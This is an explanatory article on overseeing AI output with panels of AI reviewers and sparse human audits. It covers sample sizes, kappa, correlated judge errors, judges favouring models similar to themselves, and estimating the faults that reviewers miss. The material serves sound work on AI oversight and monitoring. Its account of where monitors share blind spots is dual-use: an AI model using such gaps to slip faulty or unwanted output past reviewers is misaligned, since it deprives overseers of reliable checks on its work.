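# Oversight by AI reviewers with occasional human checks: how often humans must intervene

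## What the scheme is and what human checks do in it

AI systems now produce far more text, code and decisions than people can read, so people often have other AI models review them. An AI reviewer is a model that judges another AI system's output, for example as acceptable or faulty. Researchers usually call it an "LLM judge", where LLM stands for large language model. In the scheme described here, several AI reviewers judge every output, and people judge only a small share of the outputs. A human check is a person's careful judgement of one output, and an AI reviewer's verdict counts as right if it matches that judgement.

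There is no accepted formula for how little human checking the scheme can rely on. Partial answers come from sampling statistics, models of how measurements become outdated, models of agents that influence one another, and studies of human reviewers. Many of these sources are recent preprints.

### The steps, with a running example

Suppose an AI system produces 100,000 outputs a week, such as replies to customers or changes to a code base. Five AI reviewers read every output, and each returns a verdict of pass or flag. A rule combines the five verdicts into one, usually by majority vote, so three or more flags mark an output as faulty. Outputs that pass go into use, and flagged ones go back for repair or on to a person. People also check 400 outputs a week. At six minutes per check, that takes 40 hours, which is one person's working week. The check rate, or the share of outputs that people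 check, is 0.4%, and the other 99,600 outputs get no human judgement.

These figures, and the totals calculated from them, are made up for illustration. Six minutes per check is fairly quick for difficult material. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms of research papers, or about nine and a half minutes per criticism. At that pace, 40 hours would allow roughly 250 checks instead of 400.

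The margin of the vote gives some indication of how much confidence to place in the verdict. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats a unanimous verdict from three reviewers as high-confidence and a 2–1 split as medium-confidence. Voting can only cancel errors that the reviewers do not share. The paper recommends using reviewers from different model families because any single one may have systematic biases.

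A production system at the image-sharing company Pinterest has most of these parts. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that labels over a million items a day as violating or not violating a content policy. People validate the labels on a random subsample. The team also periodically reruns the model on "gold sets", collections of items that experts have already labelled, to see whether its behaviour has shifted. The system differs from the running example because the model reviews platform content rather than an AI system's outputs, and its labels serve only to estimate how much violating content users see. A wrong label therefore distorts that estimate but does not let a faulty output through, as a wrong pass does in the running example.

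*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) frames this arrangement as two-stage sampling, an older term from statistics for collecting a cheap rating for every item and an expensive one for a subset. Here the AI ratings are the cheap ones, and they help estimate what the human ratings would be.

### Where the idea comes from

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) named this problem "scalable oversight" and illustrates it with an office-cleaning robot. Ideally, training would reward the robot for whatever would please a user who spent a few hours inspecting the office. Nobody can spend hours on every training example, so training relies on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible, which don't perfectly match what the user cares about. The paper suggests evaluating the true objective a limited number of times and using an imperfect proxy frequently. One experiment it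 proposes would give the learning system its reward on only a random 10% of episodes.

The same paper distinguishes a setting in which the rewarded episodes are chosen at random from one in which the learner can ask for feedback where it would help most. Today's oversight schemes have close counterparts of both. In a random audit, humans check outputs drawn at random with known probability, including outputs that the AI reviewers passed. In escalation, an output is sent to a person because a rule or an AI reviewer marked it as doubtful.

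Much of the later research took up the harder problem of supervising systems whose abilities may exceed the evaluator's, which *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) calls scalable oversight. That paper traces the work through two 2018 proposals, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling, which break a hard evaluation into pieces that people can judge, and through debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) includes both scarcity and the gap in ability when it says that human supervision may be "scarce, limited, or less capable than the systems being supervised".

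Setting a check rate helps manage scarce human review time. The running example assumes that a person can tell a good output from a faulty one in six minutes. If reviewers cannot do this, extra checks add little. *READY or Not* (2026), a proposal for evaluating AI agents together with the people who oversee them, warns that mandated human oversight can give false assurance when the reviewers cannot do the checking.

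### What a human check is for

The first use of human checks is to measure the AI reviewers' error rates. People judge many outputs, and comparing their judgments with the reviewers' verdicts gives the rates. For the rates to hold for the whole stream, the outputs have to be chosen at random from all outputs, including those the reviewers passed. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out that a human sample drawn only from flagged outputs leaves out the silent misses, the faults that the reviewer let through.

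A human check can also fix the output being checked, but only that one. If 2% of 100,000 weekly outputs are faulty, a random audit of 400 would find about eight of the 2,000 faulty outputs. Checks meant to remove faults therefore need to be targeted, for example at outputs on which the AI reviewers disagree. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from many cultures, human annotators disagreed about whether an answer was correct in 27% of the cases where two AI judges disagreed, 8.4 times the rate where the judges agreed. Disagreement between AI reviewers does seem to mark hard cases, but a single person's ruling is also least dependable in those cases.

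Finally, people can use a check to correct the reviewers themselves, by rewriting their instructions, adding an example or moving a threshold. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues report, experts study violating items that draw many views and recur in the daily samples. If a policy proves ambiguous, Pinterest clarifies it and revises the prompt. It also adds false detections to the gold sets and uses them in work on the prompt. In a controlled experiment, *PromptOps* (2026) compared five procedures for improving a judge's prompt and found that repeated recalibration can restore performance after a deliberate shift in the cases. Correcting a reviewer can affect all 100,000 outputs of the following week, whereas correcting an output affects only that one.

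These uses compete for the same 400 checks. Escalated outputs are a skewed sample, so checking them gives a poor estimate of the reviewers' error rates across the stream. Checks used to write a reviewer's new prompt cannot fairly measure the new reviewer, because the prompt was already fitted to them. Jarmak therefore keeps a set of expert-labelled cases that are never used in prompts, as examples or to choose thresholds.

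### What "how often" can mean

A figure such as "people check 0.4% of outputs" gives the check rate but not the check interval, written *h*, which is the time between two rounds of human checks. A team that checks 400 outputs every week has the same check rate as one that checks 1,600 every four weeks. If an AI reviewer starts making mistakes the day after a round, the first team has its next chance to notice within a week and the second within four. According to *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), the best interval depends on how fast the system drifts, how much a batch of evaluations costs and how much errors matter.

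The escalation rate is the share of outputs that a rule or an AI reviewer sends to people. The operator controls it only indirectly, through the rule and the reviewers' behaviour. If the panel in the running example escalated 5% of outputs, people would receive 5,000 each week and need 500 hours to check them, but the budget is 40 hours. Most outputs would wait, or people would skim them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a human reviewer who tires as the load grows. In that model, escalating everything lets more danger through than escalating a moderate share. This result comes from the assumed fatigue, not from data about real people.

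A check rate of 0.4% could consist entirely of random audits, entirely of escalations, or of a mixture. The workload is the same in each case, but humans learn very different things from the checks.

### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

Agreement is how often reviewers give the same verdict, whether or not the verdict is right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* computes a panel's agreement as the share of reviewer pairs whose verdicts match. Five reviewers form ten pairs. A unanimous panel scores 100%, a 4–1 split leaves six matching pairs and scores 60%, and a 3–2 split leaves four and scores 40%. The panel's agreement for the week is its average score over all outputs.

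That number flatters reviewers when nearly everything passes. Jarmak works through a case with 100 outputs and two raters:

| | Rater B: pass | Rater B: flag | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rater A: pass | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Rater A: flag | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The two agree on 85 + 5 = 90 outputs, so observed agreement is 90%. But each of them passes 90% of outputs, and two raters who did that at random, without reading anything, would both pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of outputs and both flag 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. They would agree 82% of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa (κ), which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the raters achieved:

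κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Two raters who pass everything agree 100% of the time, but their kappa is undefined because the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

Kappa has a weakness too, because it depends heavily on how common each verdict is. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, asked three law students whether each step of a legal test was present in texts that an AI model had written. The students agreed 97% of the time, yet their kappa (in a version for more than two raters) was only 0.14. Both figures are correct, but either would be misleading on its own, because almost every step was present and chance alone would have produced nearly all of that agreement.

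For the same reason, fixed pass marks for kappa are somewhat suspect. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls an AI judge reliable if it reaches a kappa above 0.6 and an agreement rate above 80% with human annotators. The raters in the table would easily meet the agreement threshold but not the kappa threshold. Jarmak holds that no universal threshold exists, because the acceptable level depends on how common each verdict is and on the consequences of a disagreement. That seems right, given how much kappa varies with the mix of cases.

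### Accuracy, drift and two kinds of stability

Reviewer accuracy is how often a reviewer's verdict matches the human reference, given separately for good and faulty outputs because a single overall figure can mislead. If 2% of outputs are faulty, a reviewer that passes everything is right 98% of the time but catches no faults. In another of Jarmak's examples, a reviewer flags 32 of 40 faulty outputs and wrongly flags 12 of 80 good ones, so it is right on 80% of the faulty outputs and 85% of the good ones. On a stream with 2% faults, its overall accuracy would be about 85%, even though it catches most of the faults. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) measures this difference with a "discrimination gap", the share of correct outputs that a judge accepts minus the share of incorrect outputs that it accepts. The gap is 0.85 − 0.20 = 0.65 for the reviewer in Jarmak's example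 and zero for the one that passes everything.

The human ratings used as the reference are themselves judgements, so an accuracy figure depends in part on who did the checking. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two independent clinicians rated the same 50 items and reached a kappa of only 0.47.

The results of earlier human checks also become less informative over time because of drift, which is change in the reviewers, the reviewed systems or the work. A provider may update the model behind a reviewer, or a new version of the reviewed system may make new kinds of mistake. Drift can happen even when the AI stays the same. *PromptOps* defines "judge drift" as a fixed judge's loss of agreement with the intended human policy as the stream of cases changes.

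Drift can make accuracy fall sharply while agreement among the AI reviewers stays steady. An operator can compute agreement every week for all 100,000 outputs from verdicts already on file, whereas measuring accuracy takes six minutes of a person's time per output. This makes it tempting to monitor agreement instead of accuracy.

Suppose a company changes its refund policy, so that a promise that used to be acceptable is now a fault. All five reviewers still use the old instructions and pass every reply that makes this promise. Their agreement on these replies stays at 100%, while their accuracy falls from 100% to zero. If someone then corrects one reviewer, agreement falls to 60% and the majority still passes the replies. The panel's verdict becomes right only when three reviewers have the new policy. Agreement is then 40%, the lowest that five reviewers with two possible verdicts can reach,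 so an operator who treated falling agreement as damage would undo the corrections.

High agreement is also easy to produce, for example by running five near-copies of one model. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, notes that agreement among the configurations in its own experiment is not independent evidence, because they came from one model family.

Raina and colleagues found some evidence of this gap when they had three AI judges score how comprehensive each step of legal reasoning was. On Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement that also suits rating scales, the AI judges reached 0.41 among themselves and the law students 0.09. But each AI judge's scores correlated weakly with the students' average, at 0.16 to 0.33. The study covers 22 cases, and the students' ratings cluster at the top of the scale, which lowers their alpha and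 probably the correlations too. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but its direction fits the refund example, since the AI judges shared a standard that differed somewhat from the students'.

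## What agreement among AI reviewers does and does not show

In the refund example, all five reviewers erred on the same replies, so their five verdicts were no more informative than one. Most panels fall between that case and full independence. Error correlation, written ρ, is 0 if knowing where one reviewer errs doesn't help predict where another will, and 1 if the reviewers always err on the same outputs.

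### The effective number of reviewers

Suppose that *n* reviewers each give an output a score, and that each score equals the human score plus an error. All errors have the same variance σ², and every pair of reviewers has the same error correlation ρ. The variance of the summed errors then consists of *n* individual variances σ² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances ρσ². Averaging divides the sum by *n*, and so divides its variance by *n*²:

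variance of the average error = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = (σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

An average of *m* independent errors would have variance σ²/*m*. The value of *m* that makes the two equal is the effective number of reviewers:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The survey statistician Leslie Kish published the formula in 1965. If ρ = 0.5, five reviewers count as 1.67 independent ones, fifty count as 1.96, and adding more can never raise the count above 1/ρ = 2. If ρ = 0.1, fifty reviewers count as 8.5. Making the reviewers' errors less alike can therefore help far more than adding reviewers. Neither change removes a bias that is the same on every output. If all the reviewers score every reply one point too high, their average is also one point too high, whatever ρ is.

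The formula holds for averaged scores but is only a rough guide for majority votes, because panels with the same ρ can have different error rates. The table gives illustrative results for five reviewers who each miss 20% of faulty outputs, under three assumptions about how their misses are related.

| How the misses arise | ρ | Majority passes the fault | All five pass the fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
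| Independently | 0 | 5.8% | 0.03% |
| Some faults are harder to see than others | 0.5 | 17.9% | 5.9% |
| On half of the faults, all five return one shared verdict | 0.5 | 12.9% | 10.0% |

The middle row uses a beta-binomial model, in which each fault has its own probability of escaping a reviewer. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) models juries of AI judges this way. Of the 2,000 weekly faults in the running example, one reviewer would miss 400. A majority of five independent reviewers would miss about 116, but with errors correlated at ρ = 0.5, it would miss 258 or 358, depending on how the shared errors arise. The difference is even larger in the last column, where five independent reviewers would unanimously pass a fault less than once a week, while correlated reviewers would do so between 118 and 200 times.

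Polling one model repeatedly adds very little. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* estimates error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 when all the votes come from a single Qwen3 model, which makes five votes equivalent to at most 1.05 independent votes. For a MiniMax model, the correlation was 0.66 to 0.71, making five votes equivalent to 1.3 to 1.4. Going from one vote to five raised the accuracy of the small Qwen3-1.7B judge from 46% to 48%, although a judge that is wrong more often than right is a poor test of voting.

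### How strongly different models' errors correlate

Panels of different models do better than that, but not by much. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had a mean correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. At that correlation, a panel of any size is equivalent to at most about 2.6. The majority verdict was right on 72.0% of items, against 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% in a simulation where the same judges erred independently. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. An operator needs human labels to find out which judge is best, so a panel can still help avoid relying on a bad one.

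Ambiguous items seem to explain only a little of the result. Kohli counted the majority view of the 100 annotators as correct, and those annotators disagreed on many items. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of them gave the same answer, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent ones. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes didn't help much; the best stable method closed 11% of the gap to independent voting.

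Mixing model families, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends, made little difference here. Pairs of models from the same family had error correlations of about 0.44 and pairs from different families 0.39, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from two different developers.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had already found a similar pattern in models' answers to multiple-choice exam questions. When two models on a leaderboard of 71 both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random picking. On another leaderboard of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% expected from random picking. These figures are not values of ρ, because they leave out the questions that only one model got wrong. Models from the same company agreed more often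 in their errors, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even when company and architecture differed.

The link with accuracy matters most for oversight, because operators will want the most accurate reviewers they can get. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked for it with a measure that works like Cohen's kappa and counts only similarity beyond what the models' accuracy alone would produce. Among 130 models, similarity between models from different developers rose with capability. If the trend continues, newer reviewers will be better individually, but each will add less to the others. Both 2025 studies used multiple-choice questions and since-superseded models, and Goel and colleagues observed the association without showing what causes it.

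A reviewer can also share errors with the system it reviews. Qwen2.5-72B, judging open-ended answers, rated a small model from its own family as right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B as right 67% of the time. On multiple-choice versions of the same questions, the small model scored 41% and Llama 51%. Goel and colleagues found that all nine of their judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after allowing for those models' accuracy. This happens because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer.

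A more recent replication, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), used graded scores and took the median of several judges as the verdict. No such jury clearly beat its most accurate member on any of seven sets of items. On 83 items where a judge called Jev was confidently wrong, the median of three language models matched Jev's wrong answer 82 times. This agreement may partly reflect errors in the human labels, but only a second human check could settle that.

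### AI reviewers of scientific papers

Most of these tests involve short answers. Reviewing scientific papers is closer to the work an oversight panel would do, and the evidence there is more mixed.

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, studied submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with one another but at only 0.15 with human reviewers' scores. Human scores are noisy, which lowers any correlation with them, so 0.15 probably understates how much the AI reviewers got right. Noise is a weaker explanation for the paper's finding that AI scores rose by 0.45 points on average when a language model rewrote papers without human oversight, although the rewriting was meant to leave the science unchanged. If the AI reviewers all overrated polished prose, their scores would still agree with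 one another.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, give the best example of reviewers whose detections overlap hardly more than they would by chance. They planted 177 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and recorded which ones each system found. Across six systems, the correlation between any two systems' detections ranged from 0.2 to 0.54. For two of the strongest, the purpose-built reviewer Skepthical and the coding agent Claude Code, the correlation was 0.27 overall and about 0.04 for both numerical errors and faulty citations.

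These two systems worked from the same written instructions, but Skepthical had to fetch and read the cited papers, while Claude Code could have done so but never did. Both ran code to check numbers, and what Skepthical missed there was mostly statements it had never selected for checking. Their near-independence seems to come from what each system examined, which would fit with the small effect of brand in Kohli's data.

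The benefit of using independent reviewers depends on how many errors each one finds. Skepthical found 80% of numerical errors and Claude Code found 91%, so if their misses are independent, both would miss only about 2%. They found 47% and 27% of citation errors, so about 40% would escape both. An operator gets this benefit only by acting on a flag from either reviewer, which means handling false alarms from both. The correlation estimate is also imprecise, because each type had only about 45 planted errors. The measured value of 0.04 is compatible with a true value as high as 0.3.

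### What flags and confirmed flags leave open

All the figures so far come from tests in which someone knew the right answers. In operation, people often see only what the reviewers flag. Chang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Agent Screening*, work out what an operator can learn in that situation, even with unlimited data. In their setup, AI agents nominate items and a human expert judges only those items. For an oversight panel, a nomination corresponds to a flag, and the unjudged items are the outputs that the reviewers passed. Recall is the share of all relevant items that the agents found, which for a panel is the share of all faults that it flagged.

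In one hypothetical example, a conference receives 1,000 submissions. Three AI reviewers nominate 200, and human experts accept 120 of those. The question is how many of the other 800 are acceptable.

Nobody can answer that question from the pattern of nominations. Chang and Zhang prove that if the reviewers all work from a shared representation of the papers, the same votes can arise whether the reviewers are right or wrong. Before the experts looked, the nominations were equally compatible with none, 120 or all of the 200 being acceptable. Adding reviewers with the same representation would not change this. Statistical methods that estimate reviewers' accuracy from votes alone avoid the problem by assuming a form of independence that cannot be tested from the votes.

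The experts found 60% of the nominated papers acceptable, but the number of acceptable papers missed could still be anything from 0 to 800. Recall therefore lies between 13% (120/920) and 100%. The range is even wider for a stream with few flags. If people in the running example spent all 400 checks on flagged outputs and confirmed 240 faults, the panel's recall could be anywhere from 0.24% to 100%.

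A record of which reviewer nominated which paper narrows the range. Among the accepted papers that reviewer 3 did not nominate, reviewer 1 alone found 30, reviewer 2 alone found 30, and both found 6. So reviewer 1 found 6 of the 36 papers that reviewer 2 found, or one in six. If reviewer 1 finds one in six of all such papers, there are 6 × 36 = 216 of them. The two reviewers found 66, which leaves 150 missed. Ecologists use the same arithmetic to estimate animal populations from repeated captures.

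If the two reviewers tend to find the same papers, the true number missed is above 150, so recall is at most 120/270, or 44%. This upper limit fails if the reviewers specialise in different subjects, because specialists find few of the same papers even when they miss few overall. The lower limit stays at 13%, because the overlap gives no information about papers that no reviewer would ever notice.

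To do better, someone has to judge papers that the reviewers did not nominate. A random audit of 192 of these 800 papers would estimate the number missed to within 50, with 95% confidence. If at least 150 were missed, the audit would also find 36 or more of them on average. A fourth reviewer interchangeable with the first three would find at most 30 of the missed papers. Adding it might require less work from experts, who would judge only its new nominations, but it would not show how many papers the panel still misses.

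The size of the audit depends on the precision wanted and does not grow with the number of reviewers. A margin of 50 in 1,000 would be useless for a stream in which 20 in 1,000 outputs are faulty, so an oversight audit needs a much tighter one. Chang and Zhang also advise having experts judge everything that any agent nominates. The majority rule in the running example instead passes outputs that only one or two reviewers flagged.

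### When to trust agreement

Disagreement among AI reviewers is a useful sign that the majority may be wrong. When Kohli's nine judges were unanimous, they were wrong on 9.1% of items, and when at least one dissented, the majority was wrong on 37%. The disputed items contained about 90% of the panel's errors, but they made up two thirds of all items, so having people check only those would save little work. The error rate on unanimous items is more worrying, because independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02% of their unanimous items.

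In other tests, the reviewers were unanimous on a much larger share of the errors. Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, took true statements, changed a number or a name in each, and asked three small models whether the altered statements were true. With changed numbers, the majority accepted 43% of the false claims and all three models accepted 20%. Nearly half of the falsehoods the majority accepted were therefore undisputed, so escalating disputed claims to a stronger check could not have caught them. A panel built around two larger models, of about 70 billion parameters, also unanimously accepted 21 of 190 false scientific claims.

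Zhou and Lin turn this into a test that an operator could run on outputs known to be faulty. Multiplying the reviewers' individual miss rates gives the share of faults that all of them would miss if they erred independently. In their data, the actual share was 3 times as high for changed numbers and 18 times as high for changed names. The second ratio is less serious than it sounds, because all three models missed only 3% of the detectable changed names. Zhou and Lin treat a panel's agreement as unsafe if the ratio exceeds 1.5, the correlation between misses exceeds 0.15, and the excess is unlikely to be due to chance. They based these cut-offs on their own early data. A panel that passes the test may still share blind spots that the test cases did not cover.

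The same three small models made far fewer unanimous errors when they had trusted reference texts to check claims against. They never unanimously accepted a false claim with a changed number or name. On the scientific claims, unanimous false acceptances fell from 10 in 190 to none, though the remaining misses were still somewhat correlated. In the refund example, this would mean giving every reviewer the text of the current policy.

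High agreement should cause the most concern when nobody has recently audited the outputs that all the reviewers passed, and the reviewers share a model or a source of information or can see one another's verdicts. Zhou and Lin's test is difficult to run on a live stream, because a weekly random audit yields only about eight faults, far too few to estimate how often all five reviewers miss the same one. Operators would have to plant faults or reuse old ones, which may be easier or harder for reviewers to spot than naturally occurring ones.

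## How many outputs humans must check to measure the reviewers

People must check a random sample of outputs to estimate how many faults the AI reviewers let through. The number of checks depends on what the operator wants to measure and how precisely, and hardly at all on how many outputs the system produces. The calculation is simplest for a single week without drift, because every check then describes the same reviewers and the same kind of work. It doesn't show how long the estimate stays valid.

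### Estimating one share

Suppose a person judges *n* randomly chosen outputs, and the share of good ones among them serves as an estimate of θ, the share of good outputs in the whole stream. Chance makes this estimate vary around θ with variance θ(1 − θ)/*n*. About 95% of the time it lands within 1.96 standard deviations of θ, so the margin of error *d* and the required number of checks are

d = 1.96 × √(θ(1 − θ)/n)

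n = 1.96² × θ(1 − θ)/d²

The operator doesn't know θ beforehand, but θ(1 − θ) is largest at θ = 50%, where it equals 0.25. In that worst case, a margin of five percentage points requires 3.8416 × 0.25/0.0025 ≈ 384.2 checks, which rounds up to 385. The 400 weekly checks in the running example are just enough.

The number of outputs in the stream, *N*, does not appear in the formula and matters only through a correction factor, 1 − *n*/*N*, which multiplies the variance because the checked outputs are no longer uncertain. Without the correction, the operator needs 385 checks. With it, the number is still 385 for ten million outputs, but falls to 383 for 100,000 and 278 for 1,000. An operator learns about as much from 400 random checks of ten million outputs as from 400 of 100,000, although the check rate is a hundred times lower. These numbers are for estimating one share, and an operator who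 wants separate figures for many categories needs a sample for each.

The figure of 385 relies on a normal approximation. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* also gives a guarantee based on Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't need that approximation. For a single random sample and the same margin, this guarantee requires 738 checks. The paper calls the bound conservative, and large errors were rarer in its simulated audits than the bound allows.

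A five-point margin is too wide for the running example, where 2% of outputs are faulty. If an audit of 400 outputs finds eight faults, the true fault rate could be from 0.9% to 3.9%. Narrowing the margin to half a point would take about 3,000 checks, or 300 hours at six minutes each.

Measuring the reviewers' accuracy on faulty outputs is harder still, because only the faulty outputs in the sample count towards it. If the reviewers flagged six of the eight, their accuracy on faulty outputs could be anything from 35% to 97%. The other 392 checks would give their accuracy on good outputs to within about two points. To collect 385 faulty outputs through a random audit, people would have to check about 19,250 outputs, which would take 48 weeks at the running example's rate. This is another reason to use stored or planted faults, or to check flagged outputs at a higher rate and correct the estimate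 for the uneven sampling.

### When the checks find no faults

Sometimes people find no faults at all, especially if they audit only the outputs that all five reviewers passed. Let *f* be the share of faulty outputs among those. The chance that *m* random checks all come out clean is (1 − f)^m. The largest *f* that would still give a clean audit 5% of the time is the 95% upper limit:

(1 − f)^m = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/m) ≈ 3/m

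Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the exact version for small clinical trials. For 400 clean checks, the exact limit is 0.746% and the rule gives 0.75%. If 90,000 outputs passed unanimously, a limit of 0.75% means that up to 675 of them could be faulty.

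A limit of 0.1% requires 3,000 checks that find no faults, and a limit of 0.01% requires 30,000. Finding one fault in *m* checks raises the limit from 3/*m* to about 4.7/*m*, and finding two raises it to 6.3/*m*. The audit can also miss a rare type of fault. If it affects one in a thousand of the passed outputs, 400 random checks will miss it 67% of the time.

Drug-safety specialists use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. The same caution applies to human checks: if a human checker recognises only 80% of faults, the limit after *m* clean checks rises to 3/(0.8*m*), or 0.94% for 400 checks.

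### Correcting the AI reviewers' pass rate

The AI reviewers also return a verdict on every output, so an operator knows what share they passed. That pass rate depends on both the system's faults and the reviewers' errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) separates the two with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests.

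Let *q*₁ be the reviewers' accuracy on good outputs and *q*₀ their accuracy on faulty ones. Every passed output is either a good one that they judged correctly or a faulty one that they missed, so the pass rate *p* is

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the corrected estimate:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

The denominator is the discrimination gap introduced earlier. If it is zero, the reviewers pass good and faulty outputs equally often, so their pass rate contains no information about θ.

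Suppose the reviewers pass 90% of outputs and judge 95% of good outputs and 70% of faulty ones correctly. Then θ, the share of outputs that are good, is 0.60/0.65, or 92.3%. Of 100,000 weekly outputs, 7,692 are faulty, and the reviewers pass 2,308 of those.

Now suppose the reviewers' accuracy on faulty outputs has fallen to 50% without anyone noticing. A pass rate of 90% then means that only 0.40/0.45, or 88.9%, of outputs are good. The number of faults that get through more than doubles, to 5,556, but the operator sees the same pass rate and still calculates that 92.3% of outputs are good.

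The error can be even more misleading if the system's outputs stay the same and only the reviewers get worse. The pass rate then rises from 90% to 91.5%. An operator who still uses the old accuracy figures would calculate that 94.7% of outputs are good, so the system would appear to have improved.

An uncorrected pass rate can be too high or too low. If reviewers correctly judge 95% of good outputs and 70% of faulty ones, the pass rate is too low when more than 85.7% of outputs are good, because false alarms then outnumber missed faults, and too high when fewer are. In the running example, where 98% of outputs are good, these reviewers would flag 6.3% of outputs, about three times the share that are actually faulty.

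Lee and colleagues tested the correction in simulations with 200 human labels and 21 different values of θ. At all but a few values of θ, confidence intervals around the raw pass rate almost never contained the true value. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time, as they should. The correction also worked on data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, but the corrected intervals there were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

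### When counting human verdicts works better

The width of those intervals comes mostly from the human labels. If people checked *m*₁ good and *m*₀ faulty outputs to estimate the two accuracies, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/N + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Collecting more AI verdicts shrinks only the term that contains *N*, and that term is already negligible at 100,000 outputs. In the illustration with 92.3% good outputs, humans who checked 400 random outputs would find about 369 good and 31 faulty ones. The corrected estimate would have a margin of ±3.7 points. Simply counting the good outputs among the same 400, without using the AI verdicts, would give a margin of ±2.6 points.

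The correction does worse here because it uses the human labels only to estimate the reviewers' accuracies and ignores the direct evidence they give about the share of good outputs. Only very accurate reviewers can make up for this. If they are equally accurate on good and faulty outputs, a condition that Lee and colleagues derive implies that they must be right at least 85.4% of the time for the correction to beat direct counting at even one value of θ. For a stream with 2% faults, they must be right about 98.1% of the time.

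Few judges have reached that level in tests. Lee and colleagues tried seven on Chatbot Arena and none reached it, although stronger models such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark of chatbot answers, even GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, eight models judged one another's answers to exam questions. The correction would have saved human labels in 6 of 56 pairings on text questions and in none on questions with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but using its verdicts would have taken four times as many human labels as direct counting. These figures make the AI judges look somewhat more useful than they are, because they leave out the work of finding enough wrong answers to label.

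The correction is more useful when the labels come from somewhere other than the current stream, such as a stored set of known faults. Direct counting is then impossible, because the stored set's share of good outputs depends on how someone assembled it. The correction requires only that the reviewers treat good and faulty outputs in the stored set as they treat those in the stream. In a simulation by Lee and colleagues, the share of good outputs ranged from 25% to 75% in the labelled set but stayed at 50% in the stream. Of the estimates they compared, only the corrected one remained unbiased.

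That requirement can fail too. After the refund policy change described earlier, the stream contained a new kind of fault that every reviewer missed. The accuracy measured on a stored set from before the change would have been far too high for those faults. If the reviewers' accuracy depends on something the operator can observe, such as output length, Lee and colleagues suggest grouping the outputs by it, correcting each group separately and then averaging.

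### Combining AI and human verdicts

An operator with fresh random checks can do better than either method by using the AI verdicts to refine the human count. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* gives the details for the two-stage design mentioned earlier, in which AI reviewers judge all *N* outputs and people judge each one with a known probability π. For each output, let *g* be a prediction of the human verdict based on the AI verdict, and let *Y* be the human verdict, with 1 for good and 0 for faulty. The estimate of θ is

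estimate = (1/N) × [sum of g over all outputs + sum of (Y − g)/π over the checked outputs]

The first sum is what the operator would report without any human checks. The second uses the checked outputs to estimate how far off that report is. Dividing by π scales the errors on those outputs up to the whole stream, so the predictions cancel on average, leaving only the human verdicts.

Statisticians call this estimator doubly robust because it is valid if either the predictions or the sampling probabilities are correct. In a random audit the operator sets the probabilities, so poor predictions make the result less precise but cannot bias it.

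In the earlier illustration with a 90% pass rate, the prediction is 1 for every pass and 0 for every flag. If the 400 checked outputs include 18 good ones that the reviewers had flagged and 9 faulty ones that they had passed, the estimated share of good outputs is 90% + (18 − 9)/400, or 92.25%.
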